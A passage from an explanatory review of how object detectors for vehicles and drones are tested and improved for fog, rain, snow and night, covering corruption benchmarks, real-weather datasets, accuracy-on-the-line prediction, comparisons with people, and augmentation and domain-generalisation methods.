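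Newer detectors also lose accuracy as corruption severity rises. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports a steady decline for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports the same for YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, under nearly all the corruptions.

An rPC of 50% could describe a detector that loses half its AP under every corruption, or one that is unaffected in half of the 75 versions and detects nothing in the rest. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) therefore rates 61 detectors by their worst corruption at severity 3. It adds eight corruptions from a second family, some of which use scene depth. Every detector scored very low on its worst corruption. Most corruptions did moderate damage, but the detectors failed almost completely on fog and two kinds of motion blur. Panwar and colleagues' detector kept 39%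 of its AP in simulated fog with only 50 m of visibility. The images differed too, but results for fog clearly depend heavily on how the software simulates it.

COCO photographs have no distance data, so COCO-C simulates fog by spreading a cloudy texture over the whole picture. This hides a person 5 m away as much as a building 500 m away, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. The 15 corruptions don't include rain or darkness ("brightness" makes images lighter), so an mPC score can't support a claim about driving at night.

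A corruption's severity level is a setting in a program. It doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of bad weather, and the levels aren't comparable across corruptions. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each corruption changes COCO images. By a standard measure of pixel error, JPEG compression at level 5 changes an image about as much as defocus blur at level 1. Elastic distortion is stronger at level 1 than at level 5. It also moves the objects but not their labels, so a detector can lose points for drawing a box in the right place.

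Adjusting the severity levels so that every corruption changes the pixels equally wouldn't make the corruptions equally hard for a detector. Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN coped slightly better with corruptions that changed pixel values more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog, for example, shifts every pixel but leaves local detail in place. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white, which changes far fewer of them but does much more harm.

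In use, corruptions often occur together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, tested ship detectors on 25 corruptions, including sun glare, droplets on the lens and pairs such as rain with fog. YOLOv8n, a small detector, lost 43% of its AP under the contrast corruption alone and 59.5% under contrast with droplets. The glare in this test always starts at the upper edge of an object's box, which makes the test demanding. At sea the sun is often elsewhere, so the result doesn't measure the average effect of glare there. The standard set also omits faults inside the camera. Becker and colleagues simulated 16 faults in cameras and their electronics and found abrupt failures that the usual corruptions don't produce.

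Corrupted copies let a tester follow each object from the clean image to the altered one. *Differences in Detection* (2026) did this with moderate noise. The detector got worse overall, yet it found some objects that it had missed in the clean images. A small net loss can therefore hide a larger number of objects gained and lost, and it may matter which ones they were. The test also takes little effort, because MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking* page provides ready-made tools.

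There is little evidence on how well such scores predict a detector's performance in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather driving images from BDD100K and found that it kept 99% of its AP on images tagged as rainy and 85% on snowy ones. A version trained on daytime images kept 72% at night. But many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road, so the rain result is weak evidence about heavy rain. A training method that raised scores on corrupted copies also raised them in real rain, snow and darkness, by up to one point of AP, which suggests some connection. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found a strong correlation between simulated and real corruptions, but for models that label every pixel of an image, not for detectors. Corrupted copies can therefore help identify detectors that need closer examination, but even detectors that do well on them still need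 testing on real images.

### Photographs from the new conditions

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *COCO-O* from web images instead of simulated ones. They argue that software can't easily change an object's pose or shape and that it leaves artefacts in the image. They searched for combinations such as "cartoon + dog" and collected 6,782 images with 26,624 labelled objects from COCO's 80 classes. The images fall into six groups: weather, paintings, handmade objects such as toys and origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches.

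"COCO-O: A Benchmark for Object Detectors under Natural Distribution Shifts" reports that one Faster R-CNN detector lost 55.7% of its average precision (AP) on the COCO-O image collection, but only one of the collection's six groups covers weather. On that group's 961 images of rain, snow, fog and similar conditions, AP fell from 37.4 to 25.1, a loss of 33%. On tattoos it fell to 10.1. Someone choosing a detector for a car should use the weather result rather than the overall figure. Weather isn't the only cause of the 33% loss, because the images came from web searches, which return different scenes from those in COCO.

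The choice of backbone made a large difference. When Mao and colleagues replaced the detector's ResNet-50 backbone with PVTv2-B2, a newer transformer-based one, the weather score rose to 37.8, slightly more than the original detector scored on clean images. The new version lost 7.8 points in bad weather and the original lost 12.3, so only part of the gain came from a higher score on clean images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* also found that transformer backbones were more robust, though one convolutional backbone did about as well. Using a transformer to produce the boxes, which is a separate design choice, didn't help. DETR does this with an ordinary backbone, and it lost 12 points in bad weather.

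Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *XWOD*, cover a wider range of weather. Their collection has 10,010 real images and 42,924 labelled cars, people, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles and buses, in seven conditions that include floods, tornadoes and wildfires. About a fifth of the images serve as the test set. These are the results for YOLO11m, with AP at an IoU of 0.5:

| Condition | Images in collection | Precision | Recall | AP |
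|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 1,164 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Rain | 665 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Flooding | 5,151 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Snow | 1,203 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Haze, sand or dust | 560 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Fog | 306 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Wildfire | 961 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

In fog and wildfire smoke, most of what the detector reported was right, but it missed about four in five labelled objects in fog and more than five in six in smoke. The detector had trained on XWOD's own images of all seven conditions, so the table shows which conditions remain hard even when the training data covers them. It doesn't measure the effect of a shift. To measure that, Chen and colleagues propose training on six conditions and testing on the seventh, repeating this for each condition, and reporting both the average and the worst result.

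The real miss rates are probably higher than those in the table, because Chen and colleagues' annotators labelled only objects they could confidently recognise and left out heavily obscured ones. A pedestrian completely hidden by smoke has no label, so missing that person doesn't count as an error. In simulated fog, the labels come from the clear image and include objects that the fog hides. Recall in real fog and recall in simulated fog are therefore calculated over different sets of objects and aren't directly comparable.

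The cross-weather study by Mahin and colleagues is a proper shift test, because their five detectors saw only clear daytime images in training (12,424 of them, from BDD100K). The test images came from ACDC, a mostly central European collection, with 490 in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. The table shows how much of its clear-weather AP each detector lost:

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
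|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. The formula behind the table replaces any gain with zero, so the zeros for fog could be mistaken for robustness. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), which suggests that the scenes in ACDC were easier.

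Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by the share of AP they kept on average across the four conditions. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%. But YOLO11m had the higher AP in those conditions, 0.51 against 0.45, so it is the better choice of the two for accuracy in bad weather. DETR comes last, but its AP was only 0.28 even in clear weather, less than half that of YOLO11m. Its training may have gone badly, so its rank is weak evidence about transformers.

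### Staged trials

A staged trial can measure how close a car gets to a pedestrian in fog before its detector reports the pedestrian. Testers place a dummy on a closed track or in a fog chamber, measure the visibility with an instrument, drive towards the dummy and record the distance in metres at the first detection. They then repeat the run in clear air, changing nothing else. They can compare the recorded distances with the car's stopping distance, which they can't do with an average precision (AP) score.

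The track trial also covers parts of the system that tests on corrupted images leave out. Those images are altered copies of photographs taken in good conditions. The trial uses the car's own camera behind its windscreen, so it includes the effects of automatic exposure, the wipers and the glare of the car's headlights in fog.

The drawback of staged tests is their lack of variety. A hundred runs past one dummy in one coat test the detector on only one scene, and it may be responding to the wall behind the dummy. Artificial fog and rain can also differ from natural fog and rain in drop size and in how light falls on them. If developers know the layout in advance, they can tune the detector to it, perhaps without meaning to.

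Staged trials are most useful for checking predictions from cheaper tests. If tests on corrupted copies of images suggest that a detector loses pedestrians beyond 60 m in a certain fog, testers can put dummies at 40, 60 and 80 m in similar fog and see which ones it detects.

### How sound tests mislead

An overall score can depend heavily on a few objects. The 54% loss for YOLO11m at night gives equal weight to cars, people, buses and trucks, so buses and trucks account for half of the score but only 79 of the 2,908 labelled objects in the night images. On cars and people alone, the detector's average AP fell from 0.735 to 0.535, a loss of 27%. The 54% figure would suit a buyer who needs every class found equally well, but there are too few buses and trucks to trust it. The 27% figure is closer to what most road users would experience.

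An average over conditions can also make a detector look safer than it is. YOLO11m kept an average of 75% of its AP across the four kinds of bad conditions but only 46% at night. A service that runs mostly after dark should plan around the night figure.

Test images may also resemble the training data, or even come from it. EVA, a very large model, came first among the detectors that Mao and colleagues tested on COCO-O, but they warn that such models may succeed because their training data contains similar images. Data collected from much of the web probably includes sketches and snow scenes, and possibly some of the test files themselves. Video creates the same risk on a smaller scale. XWOD includes frames from dash-cam footage, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so any clip with frames in both the training and test sets would inflate the score. Testers can guard against both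 problems by keeping all the frames from a clip in the same set and by taking new photographs after training has ended.

Scenes differ in difficulty as well as weather. Chen and colleagues trained a YOLOv8m detector on XWOD, and it scored 0.55 on XWOD's own test images and 0.60 to 0.63 on three other bad-weather collections it hadn't trained on. Those collections were probably easier, since unfamiliar images wouldn't by themselves raise a detector's score.

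Precision is especially sensitive to the number of objects in the scene. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN's precision on cars was 0.48 by day and 0.18 at night, but the daytime images contained about 11 cars each and the night images about 4. False alarms, calculated from the published recall and precision, rose from roughly 10 per image to 13. With as many cars per image as by day, the precision at night would have been about 0.37, so more than half of the fall was due to the smaller number of cars.

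Published recall, like AP, may not show how many objects a detector will miss at the threshold it uses in practice. By default, the Ultralytics software that Chen and colleagues used reports precision and recall at the threshold that best balances them on the test images. If a tester runs it separately on clear, rainy and foggy images, the software sets a new threshold for each set. A detector in a car normally keeps the threshold its makers chose beforehand, so its recall in fog may be lower than the reported figure. Taylor and colleagues found this kind of loss when they kept a daytime threshold at night.

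### A checklist for robustness claims

Suppose a supplier states that a detector "keeps 90% of its accuracy in adverse weather". Before relying on that, a buyer should ask:

- Which conditions did the test cover, and how severe were they? The answer should give visibility in metres, rainfall or light levels, not "level 3".
- Were the images simulated, collected or staged? If they were all simulated, the buyer should ask for a test on real ones.
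- 90% of what? A detector that falls from 0.40 to 0.36 keeps 90%, and one that falls from 0.70 to 0.56 keeps only 80% but is still far better.
- What was the result in the worst condition, and for the class that matters most?
- Did the clear-weather images come from the same camera, the same places and the same annotators as the bad-weather ones?
- What did the detector train on, including any general web images and any artificial blur, noise or fog?
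- Did the annotators label objects that they could barely see or knew to be hidden?
- How many objects did the detector miss, and how many false alarms per image did it raise, at a threshold fixed before the test?
- How many objects of each class did each condition contain, and how much did the result vary when the supplier repeated the training?

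## Predicting performance in conditions that were not tested

Even thorough tests can't cover every combination of conditions, because nobody can label images for all of them. A detector tested in rain by day and in dry weather by night may still be used in rain at night. Anyone deciding whether to use it there has to infer the missing score from the scores they have.

The best-studied way to predict a model's accuracy in untested conditions uses the link between its accuracy on ordinary test images and its accuracy on shifted ones. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which give one label per image and are easier than detectors to train and test by the thousand.

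### Accuracy on the line

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the ImageNet test set. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The result was 10,000 new images, now called ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best classifier went from 83% to 72%. But the classifiers kept almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

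$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2.$$

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the old test images, because the latest models should then have gained least on the new images. Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the new test to slightly harder images, and they recovered the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

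In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues extended the comparison to 204 classifiers in 213 test conditions. The line accounted for 95% of the variation between standard classifiers ($R^2 = 0.95$) on ObjectNet, a test set that shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. They also found that resistance to simulated distortions was at best a weak guide to resistance to natural shifts, which is another reason not to rely on corrupted copies alone.

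Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and fitted a line relating performance in the original conditions to performance in changed ones. The $R^2$ of the fit was 0.990 for simulated fog on small images and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras at new locations, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among models trained from scratch. In several of these tests, training for longer or on more images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

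A straight line in percentages can't hold at every accuracy, since the formula above gives a classifier with 10% accuracy a score of −9%. Miller and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which also makes the lines fit better. The conversion turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2.

They also offer a simple model of why a line appears. Suppose each image is a list of numbers, equal to $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, plus random noise of size $\sigma$. A classifier that weights the numbers by $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(z)$, where $z = \theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. Now let the shift multiply the signal by $a$ and the noise by $g$, and push the signal by an amount $u$ in a random direction. The new accuracy is $\Phi(z')$, with

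$$z' = \frac{a}{g}\,z + \frac{\theta\cdot u}{g\,\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

When the list of numbers is long, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes. The shift then shrinks every classifier's $z$ by the same factor. If that factor is 0.5, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 84.1%, and one with 84.1% falls to 69.1%.

The argument holds only if $u$ is unrelated to $\theta$. An opponent who knows the classifier can choose $u$ to point against $\theta$, so the line cannot be used to predict performance under camouflage or other deliberate changes.

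Miller and colleagues cite parallel work that found such lines in object detection. Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN lost nearly the same number of points with each backbone. This also fits the pattern, because a constant loss gives a line with a slope of 1.

### Effective robustness

A classifier can score well under shift simply because it is a good classifier. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

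$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - L\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big),$$

where $L$ is the line fitted to standard models. A model on the line has $\rho = 0$.

Take CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), it scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4%, so CLIP's effective robustness was 5.7 points. OpenAI's researchers then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. The scores rose to 85.4% and 75.9%, but the line now predicts 74.6%, which leaves only 1.3 points. (The second figure is rougher, because the line comes from models that scored no higher than 83%.)

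The adapted version is less robust in this sense, but it is still the better choice for anyone whose images resemble ImageNetV2. Effective robustness is more useful for extrapolation. If a model scores above the line in several tested conditions, there is some reason to hope that it will also do so in an untested one. A score on the line is evidence only of the model's general quality.

### Where the line weakens or reverses

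Under some shifts, a model's accuracy in familiar conditions does not reliably predict its accuracy in new ones. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from another hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

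Grainy noise was another exception. On small images with independent random noise in each pixel, $R^2$ was only 0.44. Giving the noise the same statistical structure as the images raised it to 0.93. Sensor noise in dark scenes is grainy too, so a line fitted in fog may poorly predict performance at night, although the lines were more regular on larger images.

Models with higher accuracy under ordinary conditions can even do worse when conditions change. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. They corrupted each training label with a probability of one half. Among models trained until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted test. When the labels were clean, models with higher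 ordinary accuracy did better on the shifted test, as is usual. The same was true, though the trend was weaker, when training on the corrupted labels stopped before the models had memorised the errors.

This happens because a network can memorise a mislabelled image only by using details unrelated to the object, which does little harm until those details change. More data does not solve the problem, because it brings more wrong labels. In a simple simulation with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that extra data raised accuracy in the original conditions but lowered it under shift. Few detection datasets have labels as bad as the satellite set's, so the experiment shows only that a reversal is possible.

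A more serious objection is that the line may reflect the choice of tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks change the images without making the misleading cues harmful to accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of collapsed lungs, where many X-rays show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. If patients at a second hospital also have tubes, a network that relies on them does well at both hospitals, and the scores rise together. The network fails only on patients who have not yet been treated. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a test exposes reliance on such a cue, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold.

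Accuracy in familiar and new conditions can also be positively correlated across a whole set of images but negatively correlated on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 3,000 classifiers on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images. The classifiers' accuracy at a new location had a correlation of 0.89 with their accuracy at familiar locations. The researchers then searched for the images on which this correlation was lowest and found 1,000, about 16% of the total, with a correlation of −0.77. Many showed partly hidden animals or were infrared exposures. In a collection of chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on 77% of the images.

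A search for images that break a pattern will find some by luck. To guard against this, the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The upward trend remained in random subsets, and in one collection of photographs and drawings the search could reverse it on only 6% of the images. But both groups of models learned from the same data, so the result concerns cues in that data and is only weak evidence about models trained on other data.

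Fitting a line that relates models' scores in a familiar condition to their scores in a new one requires labelled images from the new condition, so the line can predict the score of an untested model but not scores in an untested condition. A buyer who has tested 20 detectors in clear weather and in fog can estimate how a twenty-first will do in that fog from its clear-weather score, but can't work out the slope for snow from those results. The estimate is more reliable if the new detector had similar training data to the others, and if the buyer has fitted separate lines for the cases that matter most, such as partly hidden pedestrians.

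### Estimates from unlabelled images

Several methods try to estimate accuracy in a new condition from unlabelled images, which are much easier to get than labelled ones. One method uses the classifier's confidence scores. If the classifier is right on 80% of ordinary test images, the tester finds the confidence level that 80% of those images exceed. If 60% of foggy images exceed that level, the estimated accuracy in fog is 60%. Another method measures how often different models agree, since agreement in the new condition, like accuracy, tends to be linearly related to its level in ordinary conditions.

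*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the method's ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.7 with the true ranking. Nine of the ten methods met this threshold on one standard set of simulated corruptions, but none met it on either of two sets of camera-trap images from new locations.

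The methods did worst when classifiers relied on a misleading cue. Classifiers that had learned to associate blond hair with women confidently labelled blond men "not blond", so a method based on confidence ranked the models badly. A buyer who could rule out such cues would need the estimate less.

Estimates of a model's accuracy, rather than its rank, can also be wrong. *ALSA* (2025) reports that each existing method was off by more than 10% on at least one dataset, while its own method's error stayed below 10% on all of them. Resemblance between new images and the training images does not reliably predict accuracy either. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) examined fifty networks that classify targets in radar images and measured what share of the new images lay close to the training images in each network's internal features. That share had a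 statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one radar test set, where the correlation was about 0.3.

### Whether scale has solved the problem

Another way to deal with untested conditions is to train on so much data that few conditions are new. Of the remedies Taori and colleagues examined, only larger and more varied training data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had none.

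CLIP did far better. It learns to match images with their captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana", without training on ImageNet's labels. Used this way, it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts. On ObjectNet it scored 72.3%, against 68.5% for a conventional classifier that was 12 points better on ImageNet. About 2 points of CLIP's score came from using ObjectNet's class names.

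CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines which of them made it more robust. Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one network on the captions and another on the usual labels. Both networks roughly followed the usual trend for ImageNet models, so captions alone don't make a model robust. The researchers then reduced the captions of 15 million web images to class labels, trained on these without a language model, and got accuracy similar to that of CLIP's method. Dataset size was an unlikely cause, because earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images explains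 almost all of the gain in robustness.

Near-copies of the test images can't account for the benefit of varied training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are, then retrained the models. They lost little accuracy and stayed far more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy. However, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds the standard shift tests too easy for models of this size, possibly because the tests overlap with their training data.

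The gains shrink on kinds of images that are rare on the web. CLIP's training data held almost no images resembling handwritten digits, and it read only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels. Its developers wrote that it does "little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models under shifts other than natural ones. Thermal images from a drone at night probably pose a similar problem to the handwritten digits.

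Results for detectors are similar. The very large EVA did best on Mao and colleagues' web images, but the open-vocabulary YOLO-World still lost accuracy under simulated corruption. Among the classifiers in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), networks trained on very large collections recognized rotated objects much better than others did, but still lost accuracy.

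Systems that combine several kinds of input have had less scrutiny. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) introduced common tests for corrupted and missing inputs because earlier comparisons of methods for such systems lacked them. A high score with every sensor working is therefore weak evidence of how a car will perform when its camera is blinded but its radar still works.

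### How people compare

Comparing classifiers with people helps show how much of a loss in accuracy is avoidable. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled the original ImageNet images and those in ImageNetV2 about equally well. The 11 to 14 percentage points that classifiers lost on ImageNetV2 were therefore due to a weakness in the classifiers.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three neural networks on images with twelve kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur and low contrast. Accuracy fell for both as the distortions grew stronger, but it fell less for people on nearly all of them. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. For example, training on images with scattered black and white pixels didn't help with uniform noise, though the two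 look much alike to a person.

Larger models have since closed most of that gap. By 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that the best models beat people on most of 17 sets of altered images. But the people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so the comparison is fair for a driver glancing at the road but not for an analyst studying a screen. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data, and the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on them.

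People and models can be equally accurate but make different errors, and the 2021 comparison found that they still tended to fail on different images. People may also be better than models at recognising when they don't know. OpenAI's researchers asked five people to name the breed of cats and dogs in 3,669 photographs, with "I don't know" as an option. The people averaged 54%, while CLIP scored 93.5%. After seeing one example of each breed, the people reached 76%, and almost all of the improvement came on images they had been unsure about.

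These experiments mostly involved identifying a single object in a picture. In fog, a driver or a detector must first find the pedestrian, and the driver can also slow down and look again. To compare a detector with people for a particular job, a tester should show both the same frames, give the people as much time as the job allows, and count misses and false alarms for each.

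## Making a detector hold up better

A developer whose detector fails in certain conditions can change its training images, training method, or sensors. Most start with the images because they can do so without changing the rest of the system. They usually try new training methods next. They change the sensors last because that means redesigning the vehicle or drone.

### Collecting the missing conditions

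Labelled images from the missing condition are the most dependable remedy, because they add that condition to the training data. In Panwar and colleagues' simulated scenes, retraining on fog restored nearly all the lost accuracy. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* also suggests how much such data can help. Its networks learned to recognise actions by people, animals or cartoon figures from video and sound. Networks trained on two of these groups scored 68–71% on the third, whichever of nine training methods the researchers used, while networks trained on the third group itself scored 93%.

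Training on real bad-weather images also seems to help a detector with other bad-weather images. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on XWOD, and it scored 0.63 on hazy street scenes from China, where the published baseline was 0.40. The two detectors differed in design as well as in training data, so the researchers don't treat this as a controlled comparison. A bigger network didn't help on XWOD's own test set, where the two larger versions of YOLOv8 scored about 0.02 lower than the medium one.

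Collecting images takes time and labelling them costs money, and even a large collection may have too few examples of important objects. XWOD's 1,203 snow images contain 5,599 labelled objects, of which 85% are cars and 6%, or about 340, are people. Only about one is a bicycle, so a detector trained on these images would learn almost nothing about cyclists in snow.

### Altering the images already in hand

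Data augmentation changes training images and keeps their labels. The simplest kind adds blur or noise, or lowers the contrast. Restyling gives a photograph the colours and textures of another picture, and weather simulation adds fog or rain. All of these cost far less than driving through a winter to collect real images, and they add no computation once the detector is in use.

Data augmentation brings only small gains on strong modern detectors. In *RT-SDGOD*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 19,395 clear daytime images and tested them in clear weather, fog, rain at dusk, clear nights and rainy nights. RF-DETR-L, a transformer-based detector, averaged an average precision (AP) of 51.9 out of 100 over the five conditions. Six augmentation methods raised this by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Most of the benefit came in rain. The methods added 2.1 to 2.6 points in rain at dusk, while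 the change in fog ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 1.7.

The same six methods gave a different result on a second detector, DEIMv2-L. Five of them added about 3 points in rain, but four lowered the score in fog, one by 3.3 points. Even in rain, the best method's gain came mostly from one class. AP for motorcycles rose from 47.5 to 65.6, which accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain over seven classes, while AP for pedestrians rose by 2.3 points. *FOUND* (2025), whose method alters the coarse and fine patterns in each image, reported a similar split, with a gain of about 2 points at night and none in fog.

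Gains often fail to carry over because augmentation only teaches a network to ignore the changes it sees in training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way of removing features. If the training images have many different colour casts, colour stops predicting the label and the network relies on something else. This helps in a new condition only if that condition disturbs the same features. Fog and low contrast both erase faint texture, so training on one may help with the other. A raindrop on the lens adds edges that aren't part of the scene, and training on fog or low contrast doesn't prepare a network for those.

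A network can also learn the quirks of a simulator. If the software always adds the same uniform grey haze, the network may learn to detect objects through that haze and still fail in patchy fog lit by headlights. Panwar and colleagues found a large gain from simulated fog, but they tested on fog from the same simulator, so their result is an upper estimate of the gain a developer should expect outdoors.

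Image generators offer more variety, since they can turn a sunny street into a snowy one from a written instruction. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) augmented 4,247 images in this way. Faster R-CNN generally improved, with AP for pedestrians on rainy nights rising by 0.07, but the researchers say the overall improvement was not substantial. A generator may also repaint or erase a distant pedestrian while the original bounding box stays in place, which trains the detector to report people who aren't there. Someone has to check a sample of the edited images against their labels.

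Switching detectors can help more than any of this. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, YOLOv12-L averaged 43.3, 8.6 points below RF-DETR-L without augmentation. The gap was 5.9 points in clear weather and 11.1 on rainy nights. RF-DETR-L needs about 40% more computation per image, which may be too much for a small drone.

### Training for features that stay the same

Suppose a developer has labelled images from several domains, such as Germany by day, Japan in rain and California at night. Plain training pools them and minimises the average error. Domain generalisation methods try to exploit the differences, on the theory that a cue which works in every domain so far will probably work in the next one too. Many of them add a penalty to the training objective:

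$$\min_f \; \sum_d R_d(f) + \kappa\,\Omega(f).$$

Here $R_d$ is the model's error in domain $d$, $\Omega$ measures how much the domains differ inside the network, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives plain training. The CORAL method penalises differences between domains in the average and covariance of the features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

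By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, and their developers reported most of them as improvements. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared plain training with eight of them under identical conditions. They used seven sets of images, held back one domain at a time for testing, and tuned every method equally, training 45,900 networks. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, CORAL 67.2% and IRM 66.0%. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average. Plain training with a larger network, ordinary augmentation and careful tuning also beat the best published results on the four standard sets where they made that comparison.

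Tuning is part of the trouble, because a developer must choose $\kappa$ and other settings without images from the new domain. If such images were available, there would be less need for the method. The effect of this choice is clear on one of the seven datasets, made up of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading cue, which is the problem IRM is meant to solve. When the researchers chose settings using the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. When they used labelled images from the test domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%.

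Newer methods do somewhat better. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports gains of 2.7 to 5.9 points over plain training on three benchmarks, with the largest gain on Beery and colleagues' wildlife cameras. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In that comparison, IRM and CORAL still do worse than plain training, while the newer SAGM beats it by 2.6 points.

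However, the advantage tends to vanish when the starting network is strong or when all of it is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its method gained 2.1 to 4.2 points when most of the network was frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network in one of these tests, the method scored 95.0% and plain training scored 95.1%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) found that information about domains added little or nothing to the largest pretrained models.

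For systems with several kinds of input, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* calls the gains marginal, but its results are more mixed. The best method beat plain training by 8 points at diagnosing motor faults and by 1 point at judging sentiment. No method was best on every task, and one that did very well on kitchen videos came last on motor faults.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues studied detectors. They found that a confident detection often depends on a small part of the object. Blurring or covering that part sharply lowered the detection's score, while doing the same to a random region of similar size hardly changed it. They therefore trained RF-DETR-L to make several predictions for each object from different parts of it, and to give consistent results on an altered copy of the image. Average AP rose from 51.9 to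 54.4. The reduction in missed objects was useful, but many were still missed. The share fell from 28.6% to 24.5% in fog and from 26.7% to 21.6% on rainy nights. The method requires no extra computation when the detector is in use.

### Fine-tuning without forgetting

Developers usually start with a detector already trained on a large, general collection of images and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own images. Fine-tuning can damage general features that aren't useful for the new images. The detector then does better in the conditions those images show and worse in others.

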